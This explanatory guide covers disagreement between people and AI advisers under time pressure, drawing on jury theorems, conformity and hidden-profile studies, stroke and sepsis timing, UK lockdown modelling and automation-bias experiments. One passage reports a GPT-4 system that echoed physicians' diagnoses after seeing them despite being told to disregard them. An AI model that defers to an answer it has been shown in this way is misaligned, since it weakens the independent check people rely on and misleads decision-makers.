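# Handling Disagreement in AI-Assisted Decisions Under Time Pressure

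## What disagreement looks like in an AI-assisted decision, and what time pressure changes

In AI-assisted decision-making, software analyses a situation while a person keeps the authority to decide. The software, called a decision-support system, gives that person a recommendation, a ranking, an alert or a summary. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces and emergency services all work this way to some extent, and many of their decisions must be made within minutes.

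Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* outlines a military case. Analysts ask a system for targets, and it uses intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. Then new intelligence suggests that the chosen target is about to move. The system proposes a revised option that uses a munition already in the area, but this munition has a larger blast radius. The officers must weigh the risk of the target escaping against the greater danger to people nearby, with little time to check how the system arrived at its estimate.

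The decider is the person with the authority to choose the action. An adviser is any person or AI system whose assessment reaches the decider. A minority assessment is a judgement held by fewer advisers than the leading one, or a single piece of recorded evidence against the leading judgement. It becomes dissent when someone states it to others.

### Four kinds of disagreement

A person may disagree with the AI. For example, a triage nurse sees a grey, sweating man whom the hospital's software has scored as low risk, and thinks he should be seen sooner. The familiar hazard is overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Overreliance is called automation bias when the person stops checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it especially where a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation and events move fast. The nurse could also make the opposite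 mistake and overrule a score that was right.

People may disagree with each other. For example, two parents with a feverish child at midnight have read the same reassuring answer from a chatbot, but one wants to drive to the emergency department and the other wants to wait until morning.

AI systems may disagree with each other. For example, a driver using two navigation apps may get two different routes to the airport, and usually cannot tell which app has more recent traffic data.

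Lastly, a recorded fact may conflict with the current recommendation. For example, a prescribing program recommends penicillin for a patient whose file contains a five-year-old note of a bad reaction to it. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to miss because no one in the room disagrees, and the note has no effect until a person or a program looks it up and connects it with the prescription.

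### Why agreement is normally evidence

Most decision-makers treat agreement among advisers as a reason for confidence, and under certain conditions they are right to. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out those conditions in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern statement. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and the members are independent, meaning that whether one is right carries no information about whether another is. Condorcet's jury theorem is that, under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), with a probability that approaches 1.

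With three advisers, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 + 0.441). With five such advisers, this rises to 83.7%. When three such advisers all agree, they are right about 93% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one adviser alone.

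This all depends on the advisers making errors independently. If they make identical errors, the majority stays at 70% however many advisers are added. Partly shared errors also reduce the benefit. Suppose that in eight cases out of ten the evidence is sound and each adviser is right 80% of the time, while in the other two the evidence is misleading and each is right only 30% of the time. Each adviser still averages 70%, but the majority is now right 76.0% of the time with three advisers and 78.6% with five. It can't exceed 80% with any number of advisers, because adding more makes the majority more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

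Correlated errors are mistakes that advisers tend to make on the same cases, and they can occur even when the advisers are kept apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but votes are still correlated if they have common causes, such as the same witness report, the same training and concepts, or even the same noisy room. For AI advisers, the likely common causes are a shared underlying model, overlapping training data and a single sensor feed, so consulting three copies of one model that read the same faulty sensor is little better than consulting one.

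### How groups lose what a member sees or knows

Advisers who meet can also lose independence by listening to each other. Conformity means moving one's stated answer towards the majority because it is the majority. The classic demonstration is Asch (1956), *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. A student in a classroom with other students had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who did this alone made errors less than 1% of the time. But the other students were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all called out the same wrong line, most of them before the student's turn.

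The 123 students whom Asch tested this way gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials. Nobody had argued with them, and Asch had told the majority to speak clearly and not to look surprised. About a quarter of the students never gave a wrong answer, and about another quarter gave one on eight or more of the twelve trials. Asch counted stated answers, so the 36.8% includes both students who came to doubt their eyes and students who were withholding, meaning they stated the majority's answer while privately holding another.

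The effect has lasted. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line-matching experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith of 44 close replications, with an average error rate of 25%. Other results they review are mixed on whether people conform less when something is at stake. In a small experiment by Baron and colleagues, where people had to identify a figure they had briefly seen, payment reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. An emergency is closer to a hard, high-stakes judgement than to matching lines.

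Unlike Asch's students, advisers in many real decisions cannot individually see the right answer, because each holds only part of the evidence. This kind of problem is called a hidden profile, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a simple example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each would vote guilty after weighing two facts against the suspect and one in favour, but together they hold three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

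Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether discussion solves such problems. Students in groups of four chose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each; all three had four bad points. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Each member read a different pair, so the group together still had all the information. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

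Discussion tended to strengthen the first impression. In the groups whose facts leaned towards candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Stasser and Titus explain this by treating a discussion as a sample of what the members know, in which a fact that four people know has four times as many chances of coming up as a fact that only one person knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

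In some groups, Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C, hoping that the disagreement would lead to a fuller search. Of these groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups that leaned towards B, which was not a significant difference. Seven of the 38 groups with split information chose A, and all seven had, by chance, started with at least two members who favoured him. A lone supporter of A never won the others over. Seven groups is a small sample, but it suggests that an argument between two wrong answers does little to help a group find the right one.

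Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. As *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when all members had all the information. Adding members may not solve this, since larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of that time on what everybody already knows.

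Sharing the relevant facts does not ensure a good decision. Experiments in *Beyond group level* indicate that almost half of groups would fail a hidden profile even if they exchanged every relevant fact, because members judge new facts in the light of their first preference. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes of typed chat to choose a host city for a sporting event. Some groups had an AI facilitator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which kept a tally of pros and cons and prompted quiet members by name. These groups shared about three more of the 30 possible facts than unaided groups did. But only 23% of them chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI-assisted groups had decided by counting the pros and cons they had mentioned,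 63% would have chosen the best city.

### What time pressure changes

Time pressure makes it harder for a group to pool facts, and the sampling account explains why this proportionally affects facts known to a minority the most. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four then has a 76% chance of coming up, and a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. If halving the time also halves each member's chance of mentioning a fact, those figures fall to 48% and 15%. The shared fact was about two and a half times as likely to come up as the unshared one, and is now more than three times as likely.

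Studies generally find that time pressure does harm, with exceptions. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of group studies, concluded that time pressure generally impairs performance because it limits people's capacity to think. In *Group interaction and group decision-making*, groups of three chose between two drugs using information split among the members, and time pressure led to worse decisions only at one of two levels of initial agreement. A simple remedy in the same experiment was to label the unshared items separately on the fact sheets, which led groups to contribute more of those items and make better decisions.

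Groups in a hurry also want to be finished. Kruglanski and Webster (1991) studied Israeli scouts trying to agree on a place to camp, and found that they rejected a dissenting member more strongly when they were under time pressure or exposed to unpleasant noise. So time pressure leaves a group less time to hear a minority assessment and also makes it harsher toward whoever states one, and the group may decide early for both reasons.

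Deference to leaders also tends to grow under time pressure, though this effect is harder to isolate. In January 1982, the crew of Air Florida Flight 90 prepared to take off from Washington in snow with the engine anti-ice system switched off, and ice caused a false reading on the main gauge of engine thrust. In the last moments before the aircraft left the ground, the co-pilot pointed out the odd engine readings to the captain at least five times. He never insisted on stopping, and haste left him no later chance to press the point. The captain continued the takeoff, and 74 of the 79 people on board died. One accident cannot show that haste caused the deference, since co-pilots sometimes defer to captains even when they have plenty of time.

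*Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion* (Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2015) studied 111 project teams and found that the effect of time pressure depended on how actively leaders managed the team's time. Project work is very different from a take-off run, so the result may not carry over to decisions made in seconds. But it gives some reason to think that the harm from time pressure depends partly on how a team organises itself, which the team can decide in advance.

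### Acting late and acting on an unexamined consensus

The nurse with the grey, sweating patient may act too late if she asks for more opinions, because he could collapse in the queue while two colleagues confer. She can also go wrong by accepting an opinion without checking the reasons for it. Suppose one colleague glances at the software's score and agrees that the man looks fine, and the nurse gives way. She seems to have two advisers against her, but the colleague may only have repeated the score. This is an unexamined consensus, in which people agree without anyone testing the reasons.

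More checking lowers the risk of acting on a wrong answer but raises the risk of acting too late. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the advisers as well as the time available. On Condorcet's assumptions, going from three advisers to five raises the majority's accuracy by about five percentage points, which may or may not be worth several minutes. If the two extra advisers only repeat the errors of the first three, the decider has used the same minutes without improving accuracy. The time budget is the time left before waiting would do more harm than any further check could do good. Neither error is worse in general. A few minutes' delay may do little harm when choosing an antibiotic for a mild infection but may be fatal when treating a cardiac arrest.

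## Work out how long the decision can wait

A team facing a disagreement can act now or use some of its remaining time for a check, such as a second opinion or a repeated measurement. Further checking is worthwhile as long as it is expected to reduce the loss from error by more than the loss the delay causes. Both losses have to be measured in the same unit, which can be deaths, money or points on an arbitrary scale.

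### The break-even rule

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 100 units, and a team acting on what it knows now has a 20% chance of being wrong. Its expected loss from error is 20 units. A four-minute check would cut the chance of error to 12% and the expected loss to 12 units. The check reduces the expected loss by 8 units, so it is worth doing only if delay adds less than 2 units of loss per minute.

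Now suppose the advisers are split. The chance of error is 35%, and the check would cut it to 18%. The gain is 17 units, so the four-minute check is worthwhile if each minute of delay does less than 4.25 units of harm. If each minute does 3 units of harm, the team should act at once when the advisers agree and take the time to check when they are split.

A check is worth making if (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c* × *t*, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of error before and after the check, *L* is the loss from an error, *c* is the loss from each minute of delay, and *t* is the number of minutes the check takes, including any wait for the person who does it. That wait can be much longer than the check itself.

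The chance of error depends on how independent the advisers are. With the three independent advisers from the previous section, each right 70% of the time, even a perfect check would gain only about 7 units when they all agree, but 30 when they split two to one. If the three are copies of one model reading one sensor, checking is worth as much when they agree as when independent advisers split.

Few people can do this arithmetic beside a patient, and it uses up time. For recurring decisions, a hospital or an airline can do it beforehand and give staff a limit in minutes and a default action to take when the limit passes. Rough numbers are often good enough, because the harm from a minute's delay varies between emergencies by far more than a factor of two.

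### Why some checks are worth nothing

The gain from a check is its value of information. This equals the expected loss from the best action on present knowledge, minus the expected loss if you check first and then act. The second loss is an average across the results the check could give, using the best action for each result and weighting by that result's probability.

Suppose a team must choose between actions A and B, and a check points to the correct one 82% of the time, whichever it is. A split team that gives A a 65% chance of being right should follow the check, which cuts its chance of choosing wrongly from 35% to 18%. For a team that gives A an 80% chance, the check cuts that risk by only 2 percentage points, because a result favoring B would raise B's chance to only 53%. A team that gives A a 90% chance should skip the check, even if it takes only a few seconds, because A would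 still be the better choice if the check pointed to B.

A decider can therefore begin by asking what result would change the action, since some disagreements don't affect it. Suppose that leaving the triage nurse's grey, sweating patient in the queue does 100 units of harm if he is having a heart attack, and seeing him early does 5 units of harm if he is not. She should bring him forward whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 5/105, or about 5%. If the software's low score means an 8% chance and she thinks it is 40%, both estimates support bringing him forward. A check would be useful only if it could bring the estimate below 5%.

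### How much evidence to demand

Evidence often arrives piece by piece, and the team has to decide after each piece whether to wait for the next. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a version of this problem during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to inspect munitions without testing more of them than necessary. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses:

1. Choose the acceptable error rates: α for accepting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and β for the reverse.
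2. After each observation, divide its probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. This is the likelihood ratio.
3. Multiply the ratios from all the observations so far.
4. Accept the first hypothesis if the product reaches about (1 − β)/α, accept the second if it falls to about β/(1 − α), and otherwise take another observation.

If both error rates are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Suppose each observation is an independent report that is right 70% of the time. A report for the first hypothesis multiplies the product by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and a report against it divides the product by the same number. Opposing reports cancel, so only the lead of one side over the other matters. A lead of three gives a product of 12.7, which is below 19, so the team needs more reports. A lead of four gives 29.6, so the team can decide.

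Requiring a larger lead makes the decision more accurate but slower. The table assumes that the hypotheses start out equally likely and that a wrong decision results in a loss of 100 units.

| Lead demanded | Chance of being right | Average number of reports | Best choice if each report costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 | 5.9 to 20 units |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 2.8 to 5.9 units |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 1.4 to 2.8 units |
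| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 0.7 to 1.4 units |

A panel of fixed size would need 19 such reports to be right 96.7% of the time, about twice as many as the sequential test needs on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But the saving depends on the reports being independent, so a team that counts four outputs of one model as four reports will stop too early.

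Wald's limits stay the same because his test has no deadline and the penalty for each observation is constant. With a deadline, the team should demand less evidence as time runs out. Suppose there is time for only two more reports and one side leads by two. Even if both reports go the other way, the result is a tie, so waiting cannot improve the decision. With time for one more report, a lead of one is enough for the same reason. The team should also demand less evidence when the penalty for delay rises. If a patient is getting worse, and the penalty for waiting for a report goes from 1 unit to 4, the best lead in the table drops from four to two.

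### Actions that buy time

A team can sometimes reduce the harm done by waiting. Suppose delay loses 3 units a minute, so that the four-minute check that gains 8 units would lose 12. The nurse could move her patient to a monitored bed with a defibrillator beside it. If the move takes staff time worth 1 unit and cuts the loss from delay to half a unit a minute, the move and the check together lose 3 units, less than the 8 gained, and the check is worth making. In the military case from the previous section, the officers could keep the target under observation while they re-examine the estimate of civilian harm, since they cannot undo a strike.

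An action that the team can undo reduces the loss from a mistake instead. If promptly reversing a wrong action cuts the loss from 100 units to 30, the check that lowers the chance of error from 20% to 12% saves only 2.4 units on average. Checking first is then worthwhile only if delay causes a loss of less than 0.6 units a minute, so the team should usually act first and check afterwards. This works only if someone checks afterwards and has the authority to reverse the action. Otherwise a provisional step can become the final decision without anyone having examined it. Partial actions also have drawbacks, as the argument over early antibiotics shows.

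### Minutes in stroke, hours in sepsis

The best-known figure for the harm from a minute's delay comes from stroke medicine. In most strokes a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and doctors can dissolve it with a drug such as alteplase or pull it out through a catheter (thrombectomy). In 2006 Jeffrey Saver calculated that a typical stroke in a large artery destroys 1.9 million neurons a minute. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* still uses this figure to explain why hospitals try to save single minutes. Saver divided his estimate of the neurons lost in an average completed stroke by the roughly ten hours such a stroke takes to develop, so the figure is an average over patients and over time.

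Trials measure more directly what patients lose by waiting. The same review describes a pooled analysis of nine randomised trials of alteplase with 6,756 patients, in which treatment within three hours of the first symptoms multiplied the odds of a good outcome by about 1.75, and treatment between three and four and a half hours by about 1.26. The relative increase in fatal bleeding was similar at any delay, so waiting reduces the benefit without reducing the harm. *Thrombolysis in Stroke within 30 Minutes* reports that doctors must treat 10 people in the first three hours for one more to recover without disability, and about 20 in the later period. These trials assigned the treatment at random but not the delay, and patients who arrive late may differ in other ways from those who arrive early.

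Delay before thrombectomy is very harmful. *Significant Disparity of Access to Stroke Treatment* cites pooled data on 406 patients in seven trials, in which each second between reaching hospital and starting the procedure was associated with a loss of 2.2 hours of healthy life. At that rate, a four-minute consultation would take away 22 days of healthy life. Hospitals still spend minutes on a brain scan before giving alteplase, because the drug could kill a patient who has bleeding in the brain.

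The average rate can mislead doctors about a particular patient. According to *Tissue clock-guided prediction and intervention of futile recanalization*, the volume of dead tissue grows by more than 10 millilitres an hour in some patients and hardly at all over many hours in others. A scan that shows how much tissue doctors can still save therefore helps them estimate how long they can wait.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually leaves more time, though researchers disagree about how much. Seymour and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of about 49,000 patients in New York State. *Prehospital administration of broad‐spectrum antibiotics for sepsis patients* quotes their main result, that each hour of delay in giving antibiotics was associated with 1.04 times the odds of death (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.06). For a patient with a 20% risk of dying, this corresponds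 to an increase of about 0.6 percentage points per hour. If the whole association is causal, a check that delays antibiotics by four minutes must prevent one death in about 2,400 such patients to offset the deaths caused by the delay.

The estimates are higher for septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival* cites a 2006 study by Kumar and colleagues in which mortality rose by 7.6% for every hour without treatment, but notes that some later studies failed to confirm this. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock* followed 3,035 patients. After adjustment for other differences, receiving antibiotics within an hour was associated with lower odds of death among those in shock (odds ratio 0.66, interval 0.44 to 0.99). Among those without shock, the odds ratio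 was 0.85, and the interval (0.64 to 1.15) is compatible with no benefit.

The main weakness of these studies is that doctors treat the sickest patients first, which can make early treatment look harmful. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia* found higher mortality with earlier antibiotics but had no adequate measure of how ill the patients were. Delay also looks safer than it is because patients must survive long enough to receive antibiotics late. Adjustment can change a result greatly. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, a study of 15,317 patients, 35.9% of those treated within an hour died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. After adjustment, early treatment was associated with a death rate only about 6% lower in relative terms, and the risk rose more noticeably after about three hours.

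*Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis* found no link between early treatment and survival, but its sample was too small to rule out a benefit. In PHANTASi, a randomised Dutch trial published in 2018, ambulance crews gave some patients antibiotics before they reached hospital. Within 28 days, 8% of patients had died both with and without the early dose, though few patients in the trial were in shock.

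A strict time limit can also do harm. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* reports that the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support a one-hour target in the 2016 guidelines. The society's task force worried that an hour might be too short to investigate properly and that some patients would get antibiotics they did not need. The evidence fits treating patients in shock at once and otherwise allowing time for a second opinion or a test that could change the diagnosis.

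### A week in the UK pandemic

In an epidemic, the harm from delay grows as infections multiply. The UK government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March 2020 and announced a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000.

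The estimate comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They built a simulation of the epidemic in seven English regions, fitted it to data on deaths, hospital patients and test results, and reran it with different lockdown dates. In the simulation, starting a week earlier reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and starting a week later raised them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). Delaying by a week therefore added several times as many deaths as starting a week earlier would have avoided. Knock and colleagues also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures came earlier too.

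The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" this reduction. In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation called that wording overconfident in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier, so the 23,000 is not the effect of moving the lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but kept the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence.

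Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, raised the more basic objection that Knock and colleagues had let the transmission rate change direction only at 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government measures. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a flexible curve and corrected some of its assumptions about the timing of the illness. In the rebuilt model, each infected person was probably infecting fewer than one other on average some days before lockdown began. They concluded that the original model gave no sound basis for estimating deaths under other lockdown dates, though they did not claim that lockdowns had no effect. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, also by Wood, used death records and likewise found that infections were falling before lockdown.

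A simpler model supports the opposite conclusion. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, fitted three phases of growth to confirmed cases. Cases rose about 21% a day at first and about 6% a day under the voluntary measures, and fell only under lockdown. They estimated that bringing all the measures forward by a week would have avoided about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and cut the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. But they assumed in advance that there were three phases, one for each stage of policy, so their result cannot show which measure reversed the epidemic. If Wood and Wit are right that the voluntary measures did more than Knock and colleagues allowed, those measures were the most worth bringing forward, and they were also milder than a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*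 concludes that with earlier restrictions the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

Ministers got most of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose minutes gave a single consensus view. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's full report on this period, includes one modeller's estimate that reaching consensus delayed the advice by at most two days (Hallett, 2025). Hallett, who chaired the Inquiry, judged the delay worthwhile. If cases grow 21% a day, the daily number rises 46% in two days, but the delay harms patients only if ministers would have acted on the earlier version of the advice.

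Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. The chief medical and scientific advisers tried to convey the range of opinion in spoken briefings, but this helped only people who were there or could see a record. Officials could also observe the meetings and challenge the minutes, though it is unclear whether they felt able to. On balance, Hallett thought the consensus method was effective, because it spared ministers from choosing between rival experts and because recording every view would have taken much longer. She recommended that future minutes state the level of confidence, explain the main uncertainties and set out a range of options.

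The missing options had mattered in early March. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told the Inquiry that his modelling group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether they were politically acceptable. The group therefore spent too little time comparing acting now with acting later, as a time budget requires. Ministers also often mistook scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions, for forecasts. In July 2020 Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary that the prime minister "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". At the growth rate Arnold and colleagues estimated for early March, cases doubled in less than four days.

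## Collect each assessment before the others are seen

A team that knows how long it can wait can also choose the order of its assessments. With one person and one AI system, there are three possible orders. In the AI-first order, the person sees the AI's recommendation before answering. In the person-first order, the person answers, the AI analyses the case after seeing that answer, and the person may then revise. In the blind order, each answers without seeing the other's answer, and the person compares the two before deciding.

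Having the AI answer first is usually fastest, because checking an answer tends to take less time than working one out. Its main risk is anchoring, in which people start from the first figure or diagnosis they see and adjust too little. Having the person answer first guards against this, but the person's answer can then influence the AI's in the same way. The blind order protects both assessments and takes the person about as long as answering first, since the software can work in the background.

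The extra time depends on how much of the work the person would have done anyway. Suppose the triage software hides its score until the nurse has tapped "urgent" or "can wait". She has already looked at the patient, so the tap adds a second or two. But a pathologist who would otherwise glance at a slide to confirm the software's count has to make a full estimate instead, which takes much longer.

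### What a separate answer is worth

Suppose the nurse is right about urgency 70% of the time, the software is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 62% of patients, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. Now suppose the software reads the nurse's answer first and repeats it for half the patients. They then agree on 81% of patients, but the shared answer is right only 78% of the time. The copying also removes half of the disagreements, any of which might have prompted a useful check.

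Language models lean towards an answer they have been shown. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The others wrote their own answers and pasted them into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers. Even so, in a sample of 58 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had gone first. The gap is large, though the sample was small and drawn after the trial.

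Telling the AI to ignore the person's view is a weak safeguard. It is safer to keep that view out of everything the AI reads, including notes. If a doctor has already typed a suspected diagnosis into the patient's file and the software reads that file, the two assessments are not independent, even if the doctor answers on a separate screen.

### Experiments with seconds to decide

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) offers the most direct comparison of the orders under time pressure. Online participants played doctors who treated sick aliens by applying written rules to their symptoms. The best medicine earned 1 point, a workable but inferior one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason. Its recommendation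 did not depend on the participant's answer, so the group that answered first was in effect using the blind order.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to revise a first answer. The timer turned red at zero, but people could keep working.

| Order | Timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed poor advice |
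|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 | |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | |
| AI first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| AI first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, it made no reliable difference whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle, but they followed poor advice more often. Their scores were still about the same as those of people who answered first. One reason is that the AI gave poor advice on only four puzzles in ten, so although answering first reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points, this affected about 6% of all puzzles. Someone who rejects bad advice may also choose another bad answer.

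At these speeds, a person would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with the AI first and about 22 when answering alone first. For a queue of patients, that could matter more than the small difference in score. If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and answering first avoids 2 errors in 100, the break-even rule from the previous section makes the extra 14 seconds per case worthwhile as long as delay does less than about 8.6 units of harm a minute. But the 2-point difference is well within the range of chance, so the true gain could be zero.

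The effect of answering first also varied between people. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into those who often followed poor advice and those who seldom did. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among those who often followed poor advice. The others did about equally well in either order and were faster when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but how much people overrelied in the first half of the session predicted how much they did in the second. Software could in principle ask for a first answer only from people who tend to overrely, and only on hard cases.

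In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched the timer on and off between five-minute blocks. They found no reliable rise in overreliance on AI-first advice when the timer was running. But people who had worked against the timer kept working fast after it was gone, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare. This also suggests that habits formed in a rush can persist when there is time to think.

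The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the process is rushed. Cao, Gomez and Huang studied this in 2023 with people who always answered before seeing the AI's answer. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, giving people less time to study the case did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to revise after seeing its answer usually made them rely on it less. A team that spends all its time on separate answers may therefore keep its first impression and ignore good advice, so it should reserve some time for comparing the answers.

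### Specialists and soldiers under time limits

Logic puzzles put all the relevant information on the screen, and a wrong answer harms nobody. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology staff did part of their real work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Each person judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown.

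The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The staff also moved further towards the AI's figure with the countdown, about 55% of the way from their own earlier estimate, compared with 49% without it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only when an estimate moved with the AI from the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%), equally often with and without the countdown. The errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though each average comes from only 19 cases. The AI lowered the average error, but it led people to the wrong side of the threshold more often than to the correct side, which happened in 29 cases. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of these switches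 may be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same image.

In other timed experiments on simulated work, people generally used automated advice less well when rushed. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. In a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, people screened luggage X-rays in 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter limit harmed performance with or without a decision aid, and participants accepted many wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people relied less on the system under time pressure. These findings are compatible, because people can accept many wrong recommendations and still follow fewer of them than they would with more time. In a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer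 errors in the automated advice with 12 seconds per decision than with 25.

In an experiment by Salatino and colleagues, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators. They had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. When there was advice, it appeared after they had read the scenario but before they chose. They attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the moral dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these choices.

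The operators did feel less responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average fell from 75 to 69 when they had AI advice, and from 73 to 71 when they had 4 seconds instead of 15. The researchers connect this with overreliance, but someone can feel less responsible without following bad advice. The experiment is better evidence that AI support and time pressure make people feel less responsible for their decisions, which could make them less willing to question a recommendation.

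### Does answering first protect people from bad advice?

Wrong advice can do considerable harm even without time pressure. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that taught them to evaluate AI answers. On six written cases, physicians who could consult accurate AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose AI advice contained planted errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a nerve and muscle test that the physicians had not been shown. Because everyone took the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped, but the course clearly did not fully protect them from wrong advice.

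Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

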